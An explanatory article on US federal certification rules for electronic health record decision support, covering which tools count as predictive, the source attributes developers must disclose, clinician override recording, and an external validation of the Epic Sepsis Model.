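# Source disclosure and override records for clinical AI under US health IT certification rules

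## How health record software is certified and how it advises clinicians

An electronic health record, or EHR, is the software in which a hospital or doctor's office keeps its patients' charts. Clinicians use it to write notes, order tests, read results and prescribe drugs. It also offers advice, such as a warning about a dose, a reminder that a vaccine is due, or a score for how likely a patient is to get worse overnight. Clinicians and software companies usually call this clinical decision support. US federal rules now call each such alert, reminder, score or recommendation a decision support intervention.

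The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs the program that certifies most EHR software in the United States. For a time between 2024 and 2026 it was called ASTP/ONC. Since January 2025, ONC's rules have required developers of certified software to show users where decision support comes from, including who developed a tool and who paid for it. The software must also let clinicians record how they responded to advice. A newer rule, HTI-5, removes the disclosure requirement on 28 December 2026, along with a requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools.

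### One alert, from the data to the response

Decision support includes alerts and reminders, clinical guidelines, ready-made sets of orders for a given condition, summaries of patient data, documentation templates, diagnostic support and reference information, according to *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, the law firm Mintz's summary of the rule behind the 2025 duties. The pop-up alert is the easiest of these to follow from start to finish.

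Suppose a doctor orders metformin, a common diabetes drug that people with severely impaired kidneys should not take. Entering the order in the patient's chart triggers a rule, written months or years earlier, that shows a warning if the order is for metformin and the patient's latest estimate of kidney function is below 30. The software reads the order and looks up the most recent laboratory result. If both conditions hold, it opens a window over the order screen with the name of the drug, the laboratory value and perhaps an alternative.

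The warning's reliability depends on the data in the chart and the threshold in the rule. The laboratory result may be a year old, or it may be in another hospital's system, in which case the rule has nothing to compare and probably won't trigger a warning.

The doctor can cancel the order, switch to another drug, or close the window and prescribe metformin anyway. Prescribing it anyway is an override, which is a clinician's decision not to follow an alert or recommendation that the software showed. She may have a good reason. For example, the patient may have had a brief kidney injury last week, and a newer test that isn't in the chart yet may show a full recovery. Many systems prompt the clinician to pick a reason from a short menu or type one, then store it with the name of the alert, the user and the time.

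According to Mintz, the certification criterion that applied until the end of 2024 listed six kinds of data that had to be able to trigger such an intervention: the patient's problem list, medication list, medication allergy list, demographics, laboratory results and vital signs. Certified software had to support interventions based on each item alone and on at least one combination. The metformin warning is based on a combination because it needs both a drug and a laboratory value. Checks for conflicts between two drugs, or between a drug and an allergy, were in addition to this list.

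The same criterion required the software to let "a limited set of identified users" select which interventions to activate. The developer supplies the software, and often the content of the interventions, but people at the hospital decide which ones to turn on, so two hospitals with the same product can show their doctors quite different alerts.

An alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may look just like the metformin warning, but it often comes from a statistical model instead of a written rule. The software feeds vital signs, laboratory results and other data into the model, which returns a score, and the alert appears when the score passes a threshold. A doctor can read the metformin rule and see "below 30", but cannot look up a similar rule for the sepsis score, because the model derived its weights from the records of past patients. The regulations call such a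 tool a predictive intervention and set stricter requirements for it than for an evidence-based intervention such as the metformin warning.

TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR integrated predictive AI spikes* reports federal survey data showing that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI integrated into their EHR in 2024, up from 66 percent in 2023. The response rate was 51 percent, and hospitals that had adopted the technology may have been more likely to respond. The survey also defined predictive AI broadly enough to include predicting which patients will miss appointments, so the 71 percent figure reflects some uses that have little to do with treatment.

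### Who writes the criteria, who tests and who certifies

ONC launched its voluntary certification program in 2010. To be certified, a company's EHR software must meet a set of criteria, each of which is a numbered list of functions that the software must demonstrate. The criterion for decision support is in the Code of Federal Regulations at 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11).

ONC writes the criteria through ordinary federal rulemaking. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers them and issues a final rule. According to its overview of the program, ONC authorizes outside organizations to test products and issue certificates rather than doing either itself, on a model that follows international standards for checking products.

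Under ONC's *Certification Process*, a developer first chooses its certification criteria, usually based on what its customers need and what government payment programs ask for. The developer then takes its product to an authorized testing laboratory, which runs ONC's approved test procedures. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, accredits these laboratories. If the product passes, an authorized certification body reviews the results and issues the certificate. When the program became fully operational in October 2012, ONC noted that one organization may act as both laboratory and certifier if it keeps a firewall between the two activities.

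Certification bodies report their results to ONC every week, and ONC publishes them on a searchable public website, the Certified Health IT Product List. Each product's page gives the criteria it meets, the status of its certificate, the developer's mandatory disclosures and any compliance activity. The listed criteria are useful because a certificate covers only particular criteria, so a certified product can be a narrow one, such as a module for reporting to immunization registries, that gives no clinical advice.

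Certification bodies conduct surveillance of certified products, partly at random and partly in response to complaints. If they find that a product doesn't comply, the developer must agree on a corrective action plan and bring the product back into compliance, according to ONC. Developers must also attest twice a year that they meet the program's conditions and keep records that prove it, generally for ten years from certification.

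### Why nearly all hospitals use certified software

Certification is voluntary, but it reaches almost everyone, mainly because of Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people. Medicare's Promoting Interoperability Program requires hospitals to use certified software. It began as the Medicare and Medicaid EHR Incentive Programs, which paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records. Today a hospital that fails to meet the program's requirements receives lower Medicare payments, which few hospitals can ignore.

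Several government programs refer to a "Base EHR", a minimum set of functions that ONC defines and that has long included clinical decision support. During 2024 a developer could meet the decision support part of the definition with either the old criterion or the new one. From 1 January 2025, as Mintz explains, only the new one counted. A company that wanted to keep selling complete EHR systems to hospitals therefore had little choice but to certify to the new criterion and take on the duties that came with it.

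The adoption figures fit this account. In 2008, before the payments, only 7 percent of hospitals kept fully electronic records. By 2012, a year after the program issued its first certificate, 91 percent reported having a certified system. ONC's *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026) puts the share with a certified EHR at over 99 percent in 2024, excluding hospitals run by the federal government.

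That jump somewhat overstates hospitals' progress. In the same year, only 44 percent of hospitals met the definition of a "basic" EHR, one that can document patient information, take orders and display test results. So nearly half of all hospitals had certified software but did not yet meet this fairly modest standard. The gap had closed by 2018, when 98 percent had a basic EHR, but the early figures show that a hospital may use much less of a product than its certification covers.

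The share is lower among office-based doctors, and two federal agencies report different figures. ONC's *Office-based Physician Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026) reports that 91 percent had a certified EHR in 2024, while CDC's *NEHRS Results and Publications*, which draws on a national survey of physicians, puts the figure at 83.6 percent. Both put the share with any EHR at 95 percent, so the agencies presumably differ in how they decide whether a system is certified.

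The hospital market is also concentrated. ONC's *Hospital Certified Health IT Developers* (2026) counts 4,058 hospitals that reported for the Medicare program in 2024. Of these, 1,951 (48 percent) used at least one product from Epic Systems, 999 used Oracle Health, and 716 used Meditech. The hospitals named 88 developers in all, and many hospitals use products from more than one. When ONC adds or removes a duty for developers, it can change what clinicians see in nearly two thousand hospitals through Epic alone.

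### What a certificate does not cover

The program's conditions govern developers and their products, not how doctors practice. Since January 2025, developers have had to make information about a tool available, but Mintz points out that the rule does not require users to read it. The criterion also does not require doctors to follow alerts. The program affects hospitals indirectly, through the Medicare requirement to use certified software. Any further requirements for their staff have to come from another source, such as the hospital's own policies.

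Certifying a product does not mean approving the predictive models in it. The information disclosed under the 2024 rule is meant to help users judge whether a model is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe, but ONC set no thresholds for these qualities. Nobody in the certification process decides whether a sepsis model catches enough cases or raises few enough false alarms, so the hospital has to make that judgment. A developer could certify a product that contains a mediocre model, as long as it made the required information available and met its risk management duties.

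The program includes real world testing, which ONC defines as a test of interoperability (the ability of systems to exchange and use one another's data) in the kinds of setting where the developer sells its product. This testing shows whether records move properly between systems. It does not assess whether a warning was right about the patient. The Food and Drug Administration reviews some decision support software for safety and effectiveness as medical devices, but it does so under separate law, and an ONC certificate cannot replace that review.

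### The rules by date

ONC used to issue its criteria in editions named for a year later than the rule that created them. The 2014 Edition, for example, comes from a 2012 rule. Mintz describes the overhaul of the decision support requirements in HTI-1, the rule of January 2024, as the first substantial revision since 2012. HTI stands for "Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability", the opening words of each HTI rule's title. HTI-1 replaced the old clinical decision support criterion, which ONC lists as expired on 31 December 2024.

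HTI-5 instead cut certification requirements. ONC published the proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ASTP/ONC, 2025), on 29 December 2025 and took comments until 27 February 2026. The final rule reaches well beyond decision support. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), it removes 14 of the program's 60 criteria and revises 7 others. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* presents the changes as a way to cut developers' compliance costs and support innovation. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a Government Accountability Office report to Congress, lists the rule's publication date as 28 October 2026 and its effective date as 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027.

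| Rule | Date | Effect on decision support |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 Edition | 2012 | Set requirements for clinical decision support that ONC did not substantially revise until HTI-1 |
| 2015 Edition | 2015 | Kept clinical decision support as a criterion, at 45 CFR 170.315(a)(9), which expired on 31 December 2024 |
| HTI-1 | January 2024; duties from 1 January 2025 | Created the decision support interventions criterion, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), with detailed disclosure and risk management duties |
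| HTI-5 | Published 28 October 2026; effective 28 December 2026 | Removes the disclosure (source attribute) and risk management duties, which stand until the effective date |

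## Which software counts as a decision support intervention

Since 1 January 2025, a developer's duties under HTI-1 have depended on whether a tool is predictive or evidence-based and whether the developer supplied it.

ONC defined predictive decision support interventions in the regulation, at 45 CFR 170.102. It defined the evidence-based type in the explanatory text it published with the rule, after commenters complained that they couldn't tell what "evidence-based" covered.

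### What makes a tool predictive

Under ONC's definition, a predictive intervention is technology that

- "supports decision-making",
- does so "based on algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data", and
- "produces an output that results in prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis".

A tool has to meet all three conditions, but the one about training data decides most cases. It covers tools that learned from past cases how certain inputs relate to a known outcome, and excludes tools whose rules people wrote in advance. ONC counts even models built with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weights several factors to estimate the chance of an event. One of its examples, APACHE IV, predicts whether an intensive care patient will die in the hospital and drew on data from more than 100,000 people at 45 hospitals. A model qualifies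 whether it stays fixed after release or keeps adapting to new data.

A tool can use numbers derived from data without being predictive. A children's growth chart takes its parameters from a national sample, but ONC considers it probably not predictive because it describes the distribution of one variable, such as weight, and does not relate one variable to another. A body mass index calculator is not predictive either, because its formula was not derived from training data.

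ONC also excluded unsupervised models, which look for patterns in data without learning from a known outcome, for example by grouping similar patients. Without a known outcome to check against, a developer would struggle to report the model's accuracy and fairness, which the source attributes cover. ONC included large language models because they learn largely by predicting the next word of a text, and each prediction can be checked against the actual word. It concluded that the accuracy of such predictions "can readily be assessed". That conclusion is optimistic for medicine, where a model can be very good at predicting the next word and still leave a drug allergy out of a summary, though ONC added that evaluation for a specific use may also help.

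The output condition excludes very little. One commenter asked ONC to cover only recommendations, but ONC refused, saying that the other four kinds of output also matter in healthcare and can come from much the same technology.

Support for decision-making is a broad condition as well, though it excludes some software. ONC leaves out optical character recognition that only makes a scanned document searchable, because it supports no decision. The decision can be made by someone other than a doctor, and it doesn't have to be medical. A model that suggests billing codes can qualify, and so can one that forwards patients' messages to whichever staff member answered similar messages before. A predictive intervention also doesn't have to be an alert, since ONC's proposal included software that starts managing a patient without any action by the user, who then has to step in to contest it.

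### Why risk and intended use don't matter

Many commenters wanted a narrower definition. Some asked ONC to insert the word "clinical" before "decision-making", which would have excluded administrative tools. Others asked ONC to regulate only high-risk tools, or to exempt medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration had already authorized. ONC rejected all of these requests. The definition applies regardless of a tool's risk, its intended use or who made it.

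ONC argued that ranking tools by risk would be complicated, because some affect millions of people indirectly, and that separate categories would produce different requirements for tools that fit more than one category. It also cited research on racial bias in models that schedule appointments. That research is a good reason not to exempt administrative tools altogether, but a weaker reason to require the same disclosures for every tool. Under HTI-1, a developer that supplies a message-routing model must address the same 31 source attributes as one that supplies a suicide-risk model.

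The risk management duty is more flexible. ONC (2024) tells developers in a resource guide that they may analyse and govern some predictive tools more rigorously than others.

The same guide's list of terms gives ONC's proposed definition rather than the final one, which can mislead readers. The proposal referred to technology "intended to support decision-making" and to outputs "related to, but not limited to" the five kinds. ONC dropped both phrases from the final definition, which it called "more exacting" but not markedly different.

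ONC leaves developers to decide whether their products meet the definition, and offers examples that "would likely" or "would likely not" qualify. According to the 2024 guide, a developer shows that it meets the decision support criterion by attesting to its certification body, with no test procedure. The developer's classification of a borderline tool therefore stands, at least until a complaint or surveillance check brings the tool to someone else's attention.

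### What makes a tool evidence-based

Under the criterion, ONC limits evidence-based interventions to those "actively presented to users in clinical workflow". They must be intended "to enhance, inform, or influence" decisions about a patient's care, and they must not meet the definition of a predictive intervention.

The name is a little misleading, because none of these conditions concerns the quality of the evidence. A reminder based on a national guideline qualifies, and so does a rule that a hospital wrote for its own needs.

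According to ONC's 2024 guide, active presentation may include medication alerts, order sets, icons and clinical calculators that users encounter during clinical work, as well as pop-up windows. Rules that run in the background, such as those that manage resources or carry out an organization's business policies, do not count, and neither does decision support that starts an action without the user's knowledge. A written rule that runs unseen is therefore neither evidence-based nor predictive, but a trained model can be predictive even if it runs without users seeing it.

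The data that a tool uses set a further limit. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), which reproduces the regulation, lists eight kinds for evidence-based interventions:

- problems
- medications
- allergies and intolerances
- at least one demographic item
- laboratory data
- vital signs
- identifiers of implanted devices
- procedures

The last two were not among the six triggers in the old criterion. The criterion, including its feedback duty, does not apply to an intervention that uses none of the eight. A reminder triggered only by how many days a patient has been in the hospital might be an example. Most clinical alerts use at least one of the eight, so this limit probably excludes few of them.

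The range of data is wider for predictive interventions and includes everything in the United States Core Data for Interoperability, the national standard list of health data that certified software must handle.

### When a tool is the developer's responsibility

The two definitions cover tools from any source, but a certified developer has to provide source attributes and manage risks only for tools "supplied by the health IT developer as part of its Health IT Module". "Health IT Module" is the program's term for a certified product or part of one.

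ONC adopted this phrase after developers objected to its first proposal, which would have required them to attest "yes" or "no" to whether their software "enables or interfaces with" predictive interventions. Those that answered "yes" would have had further duties. Developers said they often had no way of knowing. A hospital could connect an outside app through the standard interface that certified software must offer, and the developer might have no contract with the app's maker. A single customer could therefore make a truthful "no" false months after certification. ONC accepted the objection, dropped the attestation and tied the duties to what a developer chooses to supply, because the developer controls that.

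ONC uses "supplied by" to mean that the developer "has taken on stewardship and accountability" for the tool, whether or not the developer built it. A company that adds LACE+, a published model of readmission risk, to the product it offers customers has supplied LACE+. A company that builds another firm's language model into its product has likewise supplied that model. A predictive tool made by a developer's subsidiary counts as the developer's own. "As part of its Health IT Module" means that the developer has explicitly offered customers the technical ability to use or support the tool.

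A tool that a hospital builds, or buys from another company and installs itself, is not supplied by the certified developer, even if the tool runs on data from the certified software and its score appears in the patient's chart. The hospital does not take on the developer's duties either. ONC states that a healthcare provider that develops its own predictive tool "is not subject to the requirements" of the criterion.

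Until 28 December 2026, HTI-1 requires certified software to let a hospital's chosen users record, change and view source attributes for tools from any source, and add attributes of their own. The developer provides the empty fields, and the hospital decides whether to fill them in. The developer may design the fields so that it can't see what another company enters, which could reassure a competitor.

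ONC proposed requiring software to indicate clearly when source attributes from other parties are unavailable, but Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reports that it did not adopt the requirement. A clinician may therefore find a full description of the developer's sepsis model but an empty field for the hospital's own, and not know whether anyone has the missing information.

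A developer can also avoid most of the predictive duties by supplying no predictive tools, since ONC does not require it to supply any. It must still give customers a way to activate predictive tools from elsewhere.

### Hard cases

**A sepsis model.** ONC names this as a likely predictive intervention, provided that the model learned from data and supports decisions.

Two risk scores can fall under different definitions even if clinicians use them in much the same way, by adding up points and reading off a level of risk. LACE+ is likely predictive because its weights come from patient data. The SOFA score, which grades how badly a patient's organs are failing, is likely evidence-based because experts agreed on its rules. The distinction doesn't indicate which score works better. HTI-1 requires less information about an expert score than about a fitted one, even if the expert score is less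 accurate.

**The kidney estimate behind the metformin warning.** ONC lists the estimated glomerular filtration rate, the usual estimate of kidney function, among its likely predictive examples because researchers derived the equation from patient data. If an outside laboratory calculates the estimate, the software receives it as a laboratory result, and ONC generally doesn't hold the developer accountable for the laboratory's algorithm. If the developer's own software calculates it, the calculation is probably a predictive intervention. ONC doesn't say how to treat a written rule that uses a predictive output, as the metformin warning does. The most natural reading is that the estimate is a predictive intervention and the warning is a separate, evidence-based one.

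A rule that recommends a follow-up appointment within 12 weeks, in line with US Preventive Services Task Force guidance, is an evidence-based decision support intervention. ONC gave a similar answer about a risk score calculated from a fixed clinical guideline, but added that the classification depends on the details of each tool.

A drug interaction alert fits the evidence-based definition if it comes from a written list of dangerous combinations. It also seems more likely than not to fall under the feedback duty, since ONC's 2024 guide lists medication alerts among the tools that "may" be subject to it. The word "may" leaves room for doubt, as does the regulation itself. It requires software to let users select interventions "in addition to" drug-drug and drug-allergy checks, and the feedback duty applies to evidence-based interventions selected through that function. A strict reader could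 conclude that interaction checks fall outside the duty.

Many record systems have an "infobutton", a link that opens reference material about a drug or diagnosis. The old criterion required this function, but HTI-1 dropped the requirement after most commenters on the point supported its removal. The technical standard behind the button hadn't changed since 2014. Hospitals can keep using these links.

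ONC refused to exempt language models that support decisions. A model that drafts a diagnosis easily meets the definition of a decision support intervention. ONC gives no specific answer for models that summarise charts, but a summary affects which facts a doctor sees before deciding, so these models very likely qualify too. A general-purpose chatbot that a doctor opens in another browser window may also fit the definition, but the certified developer has no duties for it because the developer didn't supply it.

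An **ambient note writer** listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note. ONC's closest example is a model that drafts notes and supports decisions about what to document, which ONC considers likely to be a predictive decision support intervention. The status of plain transcription is less clear. A developer could compare it to optical character recognition and argue that it supports no decision, but that argument fails once the software chooses what belongs in the note.

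A third-party app opened from the health record may well contain a predictive intervention, but the certified developer is responsible for it only if the developer supplies the app as part of its product. The same app could therefore come with complete source attributes at a hospital where the developer includes it, and with empty fields at a hospital that bought it directly.

The table below lists the duties in each case. Unless otherwise noted, the certified developer supplies the tool. An asterisk marks a classification that ONC has not stated but that follows from its definitions or nearest example. The disclosure and risk management duties apply from 1 January 2025 until HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026.

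| Tool | Likely type | Source attributes | Risk management by developer | Feedback function required since 1 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model trained on patient data | Predictive | 31 | Yes | No |
| Risk score with fitted weights (LACE+) | Predictive | 31 | Yes | No |
| Score set by experts (SOFA) | Evidence-based | 13 | No | Yes |
| Guideline reminder | Evidence-based | 13 | No | Yes |
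| Drug interaction alert from a written list | Evidence-based* | 13, probably | No | Probably |
| Reference link (infobutton) | No longer part of the criterion | None | No | No |
| Language model that summarises a chart or drafts a diagnosis | Predictive* | 31 | Yes | No |
| Ambient note writer | Predictive* | 31 | Yes | No |
| Predictive app that the hospital bought elsewhere | Predictive, not supplied by the developer | Fields only; the hospital may fill them in | No | No |
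| Alert rule that the hospital wrote itself | Evidence-based, not supplied by the developer | Fields only; the hospital may fill them in | No | Yes* |

The last row is a "yes" because the feedback duty, as worded, covers evidence-based interventions that users select through the certified software. Unlike the disclosure duty, it has no "supplied by" condition.

### More disclosure for predictive tools, feedback only for the others

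HTI-1 requires more than twice as many source attributes for predictive tools as for evidence-based ones, and it also requires risk management for predictive tools. But it doesn't require software to let clinicians record how they responded to a predictive tool. ONC had proposed this feedback function for both types. Some commenters asked ONC to limit it to evidence-based tools, and ONC agreed that feedback would be "most appropriate" for those.

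Certified software must therefore give a doctor a way to record what she did when she dismisses the metformin warning, but it doesn't have to do so for an alert from a sepsis model, although many products may anyway. A hospital that replaces an expert-written sepsis score with a trained model would get a longer description of the tool, but would no longer be guaranteed a way for clinicians to record feedback. That feedback is one way to notice if the model becomes less accurate as patients and practices change.

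HTI-5 probably keeps the predictive definition. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* marked the decision support criterion for revision instead of removal. In the final rule's table of contents, ONC lists three entries under terms and definitions, and predictive interventions are not among them. But from 28 December 2026, the criterion will require neither disclosure nor a feedback function for a sepsis model, even one the developer supplies.

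## What developers must disclose about a tool and its risks

Under the old decision support criterion, which developers could use through 31 December 2024, certified software had to show users four facts about an evidence-based tool: the research or guideline behind it, who developed it, who funded the technical work, and when the developer released or revised it. A doctor who opened this record for the metformin warning could see where the kidney threshold came from, but not how often the warning was right.

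HTI-1 kept those four items and added nine more for evidence-based tools. It also created a separate list of 31 items for predictive tools and required developers to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supply. These duties have applied since 1 January 2025 and end on 28 December 2026, when HTI-5 takes effect.

### The 13 attributes for evidence-based tools

The nine added attributes show whether a tool uses particular information about the patient:

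- race
- ethnicity
- language
- sexual orientation
- gender identity
- sex
- date of birth
- social determinants of health, meaning circumstances such as housing or access to food
- health status assessments, such as measures of disability

These entries let a hospital see whether a rule might treat two patients differently because of who they are. Items that appear only in version 3 of the national data standard became due on 1 January 2026, a year after the rest.

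A developer must disclose when a tool uses one of these items, but ONC doesn't require the developer to say when it doesn't. An empty race field therefore probably means that the tool doesn't use race, though it could also mean that nobody filled it in.

Indirect use is harder to see. The metformin rule uses only a drug order and a laboratory value, but the laboratory calculates that value partly from the patient's age and sex. A developer could reasonably leave the fields for age and sex empty because the rule doesn't use either one directly.

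None of the 13 attributes measures performance. A developer doesn't have to report how often doctors override the metformin warning, or whether the warning has ever prevented harm.

### The 31 attributes for predictive tools

People often call the full set of attributes for a predictive tool a model card. The regulation sorts them into nine categories.

| Category | Number | What a hospital wants to know | Items the developer may mark unavailable |
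|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who made the tool, who paid for it, and what does it produce? | None |
| Purpose | 4 | Which patients, users and decisions is it for? | None |
| Cautioned out-of-scope use | 2 | Where should we not use it? | None |
| Development details and input features | 4 | What data did it learn from, and were those patients like ours? | None |
| Process used to ensure fairness | 2 | What did the developer do about bias? | None |
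| External validation process | 4 | Who has tested it on other data, and how? | All 4 |
| Quantitative measures of performance | 5 | How accurate and fair is it, and do patients do better? | 3 |
| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | Who checks that it still works, and does it work here? | 2 |
| Update and continued validation schedule | 2 | How often will the developer update or correct it? | Both |

The first ten attributes resemble the front of a drug label. They include the tool's intended role in a decision, for which the regulation gives the examples "informs, augments, replaces clinical management". If a developer designed a sepsis score to prompt a nurse to check the patient, a hospital that uses it to start antibiotics automatically has gone beyond the intended role, and its safety staff can cite the entry. The cautions might include a warning against using the score for children, or on a ward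 where nurses take vital signs only twice a day.

The next six cover how the developer built the model. The developer must say which patients the training data include and exclude, how well the data represent different demographic groups, and how relevant the data are to the settings where customers will use the tool. A small rural hospital would want to know if a model was trained only on data from large teaching hospitals, whose patients tend to be sicker and have more laboratory tests. The developer must also disclose whether the model uses any of the nine kinds of patient information on the evidence-based list, and what steps the developer took to make the output fair and to reduce bias.

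The remaining 15 attributes concern testing and upkeep, and they distinguish between three sources of data. Developers usually train the model on part of the data they collected and test it on the rest. This shows whether the model has learned something general or only memorized cases, but the test patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients, where staff order tests and keep charts in similar ways. External data come from somewhere else. Local data come from the hospital using the model and are the best evidence of the three for that hospital.

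A model's accuracy can vary between hospitals even if it behaves identically in each. Suppose a sepsis model flags 80 percent of patients with sepsis and 10 percent of those without it. If 10 percent of patients develop sepsis, then out of 1,000 patients the model raises 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 47 percent. If only 5 percent develop sepsis, it raises 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones, and the share falls to 30 percent. A developer can't know a model's positive predictive value at a particular hospital without data from that hospital.

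The same arithmetic complicates reporting on fairness. If the two rates of sepsis belong to two groups of patients in one hospital, a developer could truthfully report either that the model catches the same share of sepsis cases in both groups or that its alerts are wrong much more often in one of them. ONC does not say which number belongs in the fairness field. It set no specific measures of validity or fairness, and encouraged industry, academics and professional associations to work out which information suits each use. That is defensible, since a good measure for a sepsis alert may be a poor one for a billing model. But two developers can both fill in every field and still leave a hospital unable to compare their products.

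### When a developer may leave an item blank

Developers may mark 11 of the 31 attributes as unavailable, but the software must then tell the user that the information is not available for review. (A chart in ONC's 2024 guide flags only nine of the 11, but the regulation and the guide's own text also include the two in the last category.) The other 20 attributes must be complete and current for any predictive tool the developer supplies.

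This leaves four of the 15 attributes on testing and upkeep that a developer must always complete: how valid the model was on test data from its original source, how fair it was on that data, and how and how often someone monitors its validity and its fairness. Results from outside testing, results from the hospital in question, and evidence that the tool reduced deaths or shortened stays may all be missing. A developer that has never tested its sepsis model anywhere else can comply in full by saying so. ONC made the exception because a developer can't report a test that nobody has run, but a cautious buyer would look first for the items that may be missing.

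ONC's later guidance allows more gaps than the regulation, which names 11 attributes that may be unavailable and requires the others to be complete. In its companion guide to the criterion, ONC acknowledges that developers may lack information about tools built many years ago, and tells them to show "Unknown" for any attribute they can't supply. It expects them to "exercise due diligence" first, and to provide the information if they learn it later. In practice, a developer with an old model can probably write "Unknown" in a field the regulation treats as mandatory, if it has made a real effort to find the information.

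A developer that builds a model from a medical journal, such as LACE+ or APACHE IV, into its product may never have seen the patient records used to develop it, so it can't describe how well those records represent different groups. ONC lets the developer state that this information is unavailable and that nobody can recreate it.

Under a special allowance for language models, the developer of a model that takes only free text as input may indicate that variables such as race, ethnicity and language were not in the training data. This is true only in a narrow sense, because doctors' notes often mention a patient's race, first language or housing, and a model trained on notes can pick up patterns from those mentions. A reader who takes the entry literally could conclude that the model has learned nothing about race, which is probably wrong.

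### Who can open, change and update the attributes

The software must make the attributes available in plain language to "a limited set of identified users". Each hospital chooses those users. ONC mentions administrators and selected front-line clinicians as examples, so the nurse who receives a sepsis alert may not be able to see the description of the model behind it. HTI-5 gives clinicians' lack of interest as one reason for removing the duty. ONC didn't prescribe a layout and told developers to work one out with their customers.

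HTI-1 does not require developers to publish the attributes. A hospital comparing two sepsis models before buying either can ask both companies for the attributes, but the criterion gives access only to users of the software.

Identified users can change even the attributes the developer filled in. In ONC's example, a hospital tests a model when it is first installed and again after three months of use. The developer may not know about the second test, so somebody at the hospital replaces the old result with the new one. A hospital may also add fields for a predictive tool, which could record the name of the doctor responsible for the model or the date a committee approved it.

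The developer isn't responsible for the accuracy of anything its customers enter. That is fair, but it complicates the record once a hospital edits an entry, because a later reader needs to know which words came from the developer and which from the hospital. The source attribute provisions don't require the software to keep the developer's original text alongside the revision. A hospital that might later want to compare the developer's claims with its own results would benefit from saving a dated copy before it changes anything.

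Since 1 January 2025, 45 CFR 170.402(b)(4) has required developers to review the attributes and update them "as necessary" for as long as the product stays certified. They must do the same for their risk management practices and the public summary of those practices. ONC explained that models and the data they use change over time, and that bias and errors are likely to appear after a tool goes into use. The provision sets no review interval, so a developer could make a case for reviewing its entries every month or every two years.

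The duty also covers only what the developer knows. If a hospital tests a model for fairness and the developer learns the result, the developer must add it to the attributes. If the hospital doesn't share the result, every other customer still sees a description without it. Hospitals have little reason to share bad results unless they want the developer to fix the model.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

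The best-known argument for disclosure comes from the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals were using before outsiders had tested it thoroughly. Epic supplied the model with its record software. It calculated a score every 15 minutes during a patient's stay, and each hospital could choose the score that triggered an alert.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues, 2021) compared a sepsis prediction model's scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 hospital stays. The stays were at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, about 7 percent.

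The study's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents, but in Michigan it was 0.63.

At an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 percent of the total. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed 1,709. Its positive predictive value was 12 percent (843 of 6,971), so about seven in eight flagged stays were false alarms. Of the patients it caught, 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. Doctors were already treating the others promptly, so the alert may have added little for them.

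Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. The objection has some merit, because a different threshold would have changed the number of alerts and the share of cases missed, but it would not have changed the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The study also covered only one academic health system, and the model may have done better or worse elsewhere. Part of the gap between the study's AUC of 0.63 and Epic's figures probably comes from differences in how each side defined sepsis and its onset. If a developer counts sepsis as starting when doctors begin to treat it, a model can score well by detecting treatment already under way.

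Epic has since changed the model. In 2022 the news outlet STAT reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* that the company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and now recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan figures describe the first version, so they aren't a sound basis for judging the current one.

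Local training makes some attributes harder to interpret. If each hospital's version of a tool has learned from different patients, a single description of the training data or accuracy can't fit every version. The attribute for validity in local data then matters most, and it is among the 11 that a developer may mark as unavailable.

### Filling in the attributes for a sepsis model

HTI-1 came too late for hospitals that had installed the first version, but the published record is good enough to show what they could have learned from a completed set of attributes. Most of the entries below come from Wong and colleagues. The monitoring entry comes from Epic's *Predictive DSI* (2025), its public account of how it manages risk across all its predictive tools. Epic's own entries for its current model may be quite different.

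| Attribute | Entry | Could a buyer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Epic Systems | Yes |
| Funding source | Presumably Epic itself | No, it rests on the developer's word |
| Output | A sepsis score, recalculated every 15 minutes | Yes, by running the tool |
| Intended use | Early warning of sepsis in hospital patients | Only the developer can state its intention, but the buyer can compare it with its own plans |
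| Training data | About 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, 2013 to 2015 | No, it rests on the developer's word |
| Input features | Vital signs, laboratory results, medication orders, existing illnesses, demographic details | Partly, when staff connect the model to local data |
| Validity reported by the developer | AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | No, it rests on the developer's word |
| Validity in external data | AUC of 0.63 at Michigan Medicine | Yes, in the published study |
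| Validity in local data | Unavailable until the hospital measures it | Yes, with its own records |
| Fairness in local data | Unavailable until the hospital measures it | Yes, if it has enough patients in each group |
| Monitoring | Epic evaluates the models it developed quarterly or twice a year | No, unless Epic shares the results |

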